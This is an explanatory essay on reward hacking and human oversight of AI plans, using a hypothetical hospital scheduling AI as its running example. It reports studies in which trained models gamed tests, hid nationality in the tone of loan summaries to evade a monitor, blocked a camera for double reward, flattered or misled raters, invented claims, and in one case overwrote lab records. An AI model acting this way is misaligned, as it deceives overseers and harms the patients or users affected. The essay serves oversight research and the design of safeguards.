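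The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, even if they covered very little, and more reward for each test its program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

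In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "right" answer always matched nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English) but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. The model scored 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, so a model that used only the finances could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is about what the MONA-trained model scored.

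The model with ordinary training scored higher, even though a monitor that penalised any hint of nationality found almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary included the phrase "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it contained "very little disposable income" instead. Training had taught the model to frame the same facts in two ways because this raised its later score. However, the summaries influenced the model itself at the next step, not a person.

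The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first blocked the camera with one box could push both in and collect two rewards. Agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to do this, but MONA agents did not. When the researchers added large random errors to the approval, MONA agents needed to look a little further ahead to do the task well, but could still do so without cheating.

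An AI grader or a formula, rather than a person, supplied the approval in these experiments. The results therefore show how MONA changes an agent's incentives, but not whether human reviewers would forecast well enough to guide the agent.

### Why approval has to come before the results

MONA works only if the overseer judges an action without seeing its results. If approval depends on results, a trick that improves them also earns more approval, so the agent still learns it.

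Farquhar and colleagues showed this in another loan experiment. They based approval of each summary on the decision a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. Although the agent was still trained to look only one step ahead, it again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the other model reacted to it. The researchers warn that even a prediction market could cause this problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

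Last month's results would probably influence a hospital reviewer's forecast for this month, even though the reviewer seems to meet the condition by signing before anyone moves a scan. If waits fell after the previous plan, the reviewer may expect the next one to work too, before any late diagnoses from the previous plan have surfaced.

### What MONA leaves open

MONA removes the reward for tricks that need several steps, but not for tricks that need only one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the current ones, including the current approval. The agent can therefore still gain by making a rater "think the action will lead to desirable outcomes". The researchers note that letting the agent argue for its action can make this kind of reward hacking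 more likely, though overseers may want to hear its reasons before they decide.

This is a serious gap for plan-level oversight, where the overseer approves the whole plan as a single step. A false forecast, a buried harm or an air of authority can mislead the overseer within that step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. The hospital could ask for approval of 20 postponements at a time, but then each request might look harmless, just as nobody would have reason to stop a single rebooking. Each request needs to cover enough postponements for the harm to be visible, but still be small enough for the reviewer to check.

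MONA can also reduce performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who approved only moves that looked good would have discouraged it. A hospital reviewer might turn down an unfamiliar schedule that would have shortened waits without harming anyone. The researchers proposed MONA for systems much more capable than those of 2025. They did not recommend it for the 2025 systems because of the possible loss of performance and because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

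### How training enlarges a small difference

A trick within a single step doesn't have to work very well for training to spread it. Take an invented example in which the scheduling AI has two descriptions of the same harmful plan. One puts the harm first and wins approval 60% of the time. The other puts the results first and wins 70%, a difference that the framing effects in moral judgment make plausible. At the start, the AI uses each description half the time. Training then changes the probabilities by this rule:

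new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(approval / β)

β sets how strongly training keeps the AI close to its earlier behaviour, so a smaller β means more pressure to win approval. With β = 0.05, the odds of the results-first description grow by a factor of exp(0.10 / 0.05), or about 7.4. Its probability rises from 50% to 7.4 / 8.4, or about 88%.

| Training | Uses the results-first description | Average approval |
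|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 65% |
| β = 0.05 | about 88% | about 69% |
| β = 0.01 | over 99.9% | about 70% |

The plan and its two late diagnoses are the same in every row. The hospital would see its approval rate rise by at most five points, which it could easily mistake for better planning, while the harm-first description almost disappeared.

The rule is the exact solution to maximising reward with a penalty for drift, though real training only approximates it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study why training can make an AI agree with users who are wrong. They prove that training makes an unwanted behaviour more common when it is over-represented among the outputs that raters score highly. (Their β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so a larger value means more pressure.)

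To see how often this condition holds, they took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models scored agreement higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the error became more common as the number of replies grew. On the other questions, the same procedure made the AI more truthful.

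Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer an answer that confirms it. The hospital manager is in this position if they set the target for emergency waits and then review the plan for reaching it.

### Convincing outputs and better ones

The best-known experiment on whether this training misleads people is now partly of historical interest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked 45 people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The share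 of wrong outputs that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in two versions of the reading task, and from 30% to 48% in programming.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the set-up. The software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the passage, so the AI could learn little except how to sound right. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking. They retested only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study, so Wen and colleagues' figures may still hold for the AI they trained. But those figures are weak evidence about normal training.

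Plan reviewers, however, often lack information. A reviewer who reads a forecast of two late diagnoses but does not have the patient data is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the passage.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this kind of ignorance on purpose. Their chatbots advised shoppers about three products whose features only the chatbot could see. The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. An AI model stood in for the shoppers during training, but 200 people then tried the finished chatbots:

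| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product that lacked the required feature had a value of −1, and buying the cheapest suitable product had a value of 1. Until they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the chatbot that misled them and the one that helped them.

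In a second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the same group examined what one of the chatbots had learned from the immediate ratings. When it had no information about a feature the shopper wanted, it claimed that the cheapest product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The training weakened the connection between the model's estimates and what it told shoppers more than it confused the model about the facts.

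Liang and colleagues recommend simulating outcomes as the remedy, which seems to contradict MONA's rule against judging by results. Their simulation draws on facts that the chatbot's sales talk cannot change, so the chatbot gets no reward for exaggerating. Farquhar and colleagues reply that feedback based on outcomes can bring back tricks that take several steps, and they would use other methods against exaggeration. At the hospital, a simulator that estimated late diagnoses from patient records could expose a false forecast, but it could also reward an AI for keeping late diagnoses out of the simulator's count.

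Newer work suggests that training can reward an AI for inventing claims even when it has real evidence to use. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) gave small AI models the role of prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence. The models' only goal was to move a juror, played by another AI, towards conviction. With a sceptical juror, 100 rounds of training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Logical arguments were persuasive too, but the reward treated them the same as inventions.

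As training went on, the prosecutor also got worse at recognising that claims it had made up were false when the researchers asked about them. If a reviewer asks the scheduling AI to confirm its forecast, the AI might therefore confirm a false forecast without recognising the error.

None of these experiments trained an AI on people's approval of plans that harm someone else. The shoppers were themselves harmed by bad advice and could feel cheated afterwards. A hospital reviewer who approves a harmful plan may never meet the two patients, so the reviewer's later ratings would be less likely to correct the AI.

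### What can offset the pressure

Training amplifies any difference in how often raters approve plans, including desirable differences. Suppose reviewers distrusted plans that made the bad news easy to miss, and approved 70% of plans that described the harm first but 60% of the others. The same rule would then lead the AI to usually describe the harm first. Chandna and colleagues restored the missing passages and found that informed raters can have this effect.

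True answers can also be more persuasive than false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an AI adviser persuaded people in 81% of conversations when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one, even though participants got no feedback. In a version with short hints instead of conversations, feedback reduced people's reliance on unhelpful hints from 29% to 4%. But an adviser that can persuade people of false answers almost half the time still has an incentive to give them when the truth would win less approval. Truth would also have less of an advantage with reviewers who habitually skim plans.

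Developers can add a separate check for harm and subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making an AI more sycophantic. By the same reasoning, a penalty of 0.10 on the results-first description would cancel its advantage in the hospital example, so the AI would keep using each description half the time. But the check has to recognise the slanted description reliably. The loan model passed its monitor's checks while still using nationality, so a weak check can teach an AI to hide the problem better. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining penalties with guidance on acceptable arguments and a small amount of training on honest examples. Teaching the model to detect invented claims did not reliably make it more honest.

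An AI's existing habits also matter. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still did not mention nationality openly, probably because earlier training had taught it not to, but it kept encoding nationality in its tone, and the discrimination continued.

Such habits can slow the growth of a bias if the AI rarely uses the slanted description at first. Suppose the scheduling AI initially uses the results-first description only 1% of the time. With β = 0.05, training raises this to about 7% instead of 88%. With β = 0.01, it still reaches about 99.6%. Good values therefore protect patients best when the developer trains gently, or when the AI never produces the slanted description, because training cannot reward an output that never occurs.

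## Ways to ask for approval that keep the harm in view

A hospital that buys a scheduling AI can change the form reviewers use to approve the AI's plans, even though it usually can't change how the developer trained the AI. If the developer also trains the AI on those approvals, a better form changes what the training rewards.

Reviewers may approve a harmful plan for any of four reasons, and each has a different remedy. A reviewer who finds the harm justified can judge what the plan does to people before reading the promised results. A reviewer inclined to defer to the AI can form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Reviewers who miss harms need fewer requests and some help spotting the dangerous ones. Reviewers misled by a false forecast need a second estimate from someone else.

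### Judging the method before the results

Reviewers could rate a plan's method before they see its promised results. The first screen would show that the hospital will postpone 400 scans and that two late diagnoses are likely, without mentioning emergency waits. The reviewer would rate this as acceptable, acceptable only for a large benefit, or unacceptable. The second screen would add the promised results, and the reviewer would then decide whether to approve the plan, giving a reason for any change of mind.

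The two ratings show how many approvals depend on the forecast. Suppose 45 of 100 reviewers call the method unacceptable, and 25 of those 45 approve the plan after reading that waits will fall by 30%. They may be right to approve it. But if waits fall by only 5%, the hospital knows which approvals depended on the inaccurate forecast.

Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners record their analysis of crime-scene evidence before they learn about a suspect. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) recommends an expanded version for mental health experts who advise courts, because knowing about one's own biases is not enough to remove them. The comparison with plans is imperfect because a plan's benefit affects whether its harm is justified, while a suspect's confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. Reviewers therefore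 have to see the promised results before they decide. They may also stick to their first rating, as most participants did in Mun and colleagues' study, and reject a plan whose harm is justified.

The hospital can also forbid some methods whatever their results. If reviewers only weigh benefits against harms, a large enough promised benefit will always outweigh the harm. A reviewer who accepts one late diagnosis for every 15% cut in emergency waits will accept two for a 30% cut, and four if the AI promises 60%. A rule against postponing scans for patients with worrying symptoms doesn't depend on a forecast, so the AI can't get around it by exaggerating the benefit.

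However, an AI might get past the hospital's rules by changing the records. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated workplaces, an agent overwrote lab results so that more patients would qualify for a trial. The hospital should therefore apply its rules to records the AI can't edit. It will still need reviewers, because rules only cover harms that someone thought of in advance.

The form can also name the people who bear the harm and the person who approves it. Nobody knows which two patients will be diagnosed late, but the form can group the 400 patients by why their doctors ordered the scans. In the mine-train experiments, people tended to be stricter when the text drew attention to the miner or to the robot's programmers, although they were judging a story rather than signing an approval.

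Whoever approves a plan should not gain from it. Mitchell and colleagues call this principle role separation. For example, a manager judged on emergency waits could set the target, and a doctor responsible for the postponed patients could decide on the plan.

### Deciding before the AI does

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and was right 75% of the time.

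Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button to ask for the suggestion, or make their own choice first. The table shows how they did at picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
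| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without any AI. It made no significant difference over all the questions, perhaps because people also rejected some correct suggestions. Kokje et al. (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but that people also ignored correct advice more often.

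The three forcing steps worked about equally well, so Buçinca and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose with these steps from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking, but didn't rise significantly among the rest.

Another approach is for the AI to describe the case instead of recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose whether to call for medical help or the police in mental health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a description of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI. The scheduling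 AI could list the patients whose scans might wait, with the risk to each, and let the reviewer decide how many to postpone.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied cognitive forcing to AI plans. In their main experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as reorganising meeting minutes. Three of the plans had a planted fault: an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. Before giving a final verdict, one group identified an assumption behind a step in the plan, another considered what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

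People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who imagined a failure accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". However, in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as with no question. The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to add either question to an approval form. Also, the faults planted in the work made the writing worse but didn't harm anyone.

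Before opening the AI's plan, reviewers at the hospital could write down how many scans they would postpone. Someone who wrote 100 would then have a reason to question a plan to postpone 400. This works best if the AI hasn't already influenced their number. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors after it stopped advising them. A manager who has read the AI's plans for a year might likewise write down a number influenced by those plans.

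The hospital can also use these records to check whether the AI improves decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, advises recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Researchers can then count how often the AI turned a right decision into a wrong one and how often it corrected a mistake.

### When checking makes people more confident

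Research on scalable oversight studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In an influential 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot did alone. In the AAAI conference paper *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and doubted that people had caught the chatbot's mistakes.

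In the factual quiz, participants who got the answer right had sent the chatbot fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who got it wrong (5.6). Accuracy was highest among those who sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. Harder questions could also explain the pattern, by leading to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did not appear in a second task, about long stories.

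The suggested strategy can look like good oversight even when the person detects no errors. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers, the chatbot gets 75% right, and the person accepts the chatbot's answer whenever they don't know. Together they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85% right. As questions get harder and the person knows fewer answers, the pair's advantage over the chatbot alone disappears.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The AI alone got 75% right, and people who chatted with it got 69%. People who also read AI-written arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the AI alone.

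The second experiment gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants stated how confident they were in each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but not always. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

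The research questions did not help. Participants who had them got 73% of the answers right, those who didn't got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%. Specialists later judged that only 39% of the research questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

After doing their research, people in both groups also became more confident in the AI's answer. This happened even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". All the participants had stated their own view before seeing the AI's. Doing so did not prevent the problem, although the problem might have been worse otherwise.

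The participants were not specialists in most of these subjects, and both AI models are from 2023. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods, so their results provide little evidence about more elaborate ones, such as longer debates between AIs.

A hospital reviewer could make the same mistake by looking up whether follow-up scans can usually wait. A more useful check would be likely to fail if the plan is bad. For example, the reviewer could read 20 randomly chosen records from the 400. If 40 of the patients have worrying symptoms, the sample has a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only two do, the chance is about 10%, so the sample would expose a careless selection but probably not a rare mistake.

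### Helping reviewers notice the harm

People who have already approved dozens of requests rarely stop a dangerous one, so the hospital should ask for approval less often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which an agent may act without asking, and presenting related actions together for approval. The scheduling AI could move appointments within the same day on its own, and submit one plan for all the scans it wants to postpone by weeks.

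Software can also screen plans before a person reads them. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most human testers let through. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* describes a medical version that hides predictions likely to be wrong, but tests it with simulated clinician decisions.

Screening could make reviewers less careful with the plans it doesn't flag. Suppose reviewers notice the harm in 60% of harmful plans without screening. The hospital then adds software that flags 80% of harmful plans, and reviewers notice the harm in 90% of the flagged ones but only 40% of the others. Overall, they now notice the harm in 80% of harmful plans (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). If half of those who notice the harm object, the chance that a harmful plan passes falls from 70% to 60%. But for a harmful plan that the software misses, the chance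 rises from 70% to 80%.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to monitor the reviewers themselves. Their paper reports no experiments, and support for the proposals varies:

| Proposal | What the hospital would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-commitment | Have reviewers record their own decision first | Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance, but no overall gain in accuracy |
| Reasoning probes | Ask which assumption an approval rests on | Ghosh and colleagues tested a similar question, with conflicting results |
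| Canaries | Plant harmful plans to see whether reviewers catch them | Anthropic's planted command measured attention, not whether planting improves it |
| Evidence-seeking signatures | Track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal, untested in the paper |
| Style-fatigue analysis | Check whether the AI's plans become more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | New proposal, untested in the paper |
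| Breaks and rotation | Limit how long one person reviews plans | Based on research into fatigue, untested in the paper |

Planting harmful plans among the real ones might also keep reviewers alert, because they would see harmful plans more often, but the hospital would have to make sure nobody carries out the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. A reviewer who knows the hospital tracks reading time might also just leave the plan open for longer.

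### Testing the forecast

If the AI's numbers are wrong, even a careful reviewer can approve a bad plan. The hospital's analysts could make their own forecast from patient records without first seeing the AI's. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that analysts who started from the AI's figure might find reasons to believe it.

The hospital should also compare each forecast with what happens. Before it approves a plan, it should decide what counts as a late diagnosis and when to count late diagnoses, so that the AI can't improve its record by changing the definition.

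The outcome of a single plan provides little evidence of how well the AI forecasts rare harms. If the AI is right to expect two late diagnoses, there is still about a 14% chance of four or more and a 2% chance of six or more, so four would be weak evidence against the forecast. Over ten such plans, the AI would predict 20 late diagnoses in total, and 40 would be very hard to explain as bad luck. But the hospital would learn this only after several plans had harmed people, so it still needs the independent forecast beforehand.

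A developer who trains the AI with MONA should keep these later results out of the training reward, because MONA relies on approval that doesn't depend on outcomes. The hospital can still use the results to decide how far to trust the next forecast.

It should also compare the approved plan with the AI's actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's account of its work against the raw log. The comparison could reveal that the AI had dropped a condition of the plan, such as keeping appointments for patients with worrying symptoms.

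### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs and intervene. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse those outputs. The Act specifically expects overseers to remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion without checking it properly.

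Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision. A manager could take a course on automation bias and still approve the next plan after reading only the 30% figure. Comparing reviewers' first and final decisions would give the hospital better evidence than a training certificate.

### The cost of stricter review

Stricter review also delays or blocks useful plans. Suppose the AI submits 100 plans, of which 80 would do more good than harm and 20 more harm than good. Under the old form, reviewers approve 95% of the good plans and 70% of the bad ones. Under a stricter form, they approve 80% and 40%. The stricter form stops six more bad plans but blocks 12 more good ones. Ignoring the time spent on review, it is worthwhile only if the average bad plan does more than twice as much net harm as the average good plan does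 net good.

A more thorough approval process is more worthwhile when the harm is permanent, as it may be with a late cancer diagnosis. A short form and a later check may be enough for a plan that staff can easily undo.

Reviewers also have to tolerate the extra steps. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in fields such as healthcare to be more willing to accept such steps than consumers are.

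### Rewriting the hospital's request

The original request put the 30% fall in waits first and the late diagnoses last. A new version could have four screens. The reviewer completes the first before seeing any part of the plan:

> Emergency waits are too long, and postponing follow-up scans would free the scanners. What is the largest number of scans you would postpone? How many late diagnoses would you accept?

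The next screen describes the method and the harm:

> This plan postpones follow-up scans for 400 patients. Two of them are likely to get a late diagnosis, which may be impossible to put right. Nobody has asked these patients whether they are willing to wait. You can open their records, grouped by the reason for the scan. Is this acceptable, acceptable only for a large benefit, or unacceptable?

The reviewer then sees the results, with invented figures here for the second estimate:

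> The scheduling AI predicts that emergency waits will fall by 30%. Hospital analysts, who had not seen that forecast, expect waits to fall by 10–25% and two to five diagnoses to be late.

The last screen asks for a decision:

> You wrote that you would postpone at most 100 scans. You can approve postponing all 400, approve fewer, return the plan with conditions, or reject it. The record will show your name, your reasons and both forecasts. In 12 months, the analysts will count the late diagnoses.

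Before any of this, software would check the 400 names against the hospital's prohibitions and remove patients with worrying symptoms. Reviewers who are only partly persuaded could approve a smaller number.

The new request can't reveal a harm that the AI, the analysts and the software have all overlooked. It also takes longer to complete, and a manager who sees it every day may start clicking through it like any other prompt. The hospital could use it only for plans that postpone or withhold care, and use a single screen for the rest.
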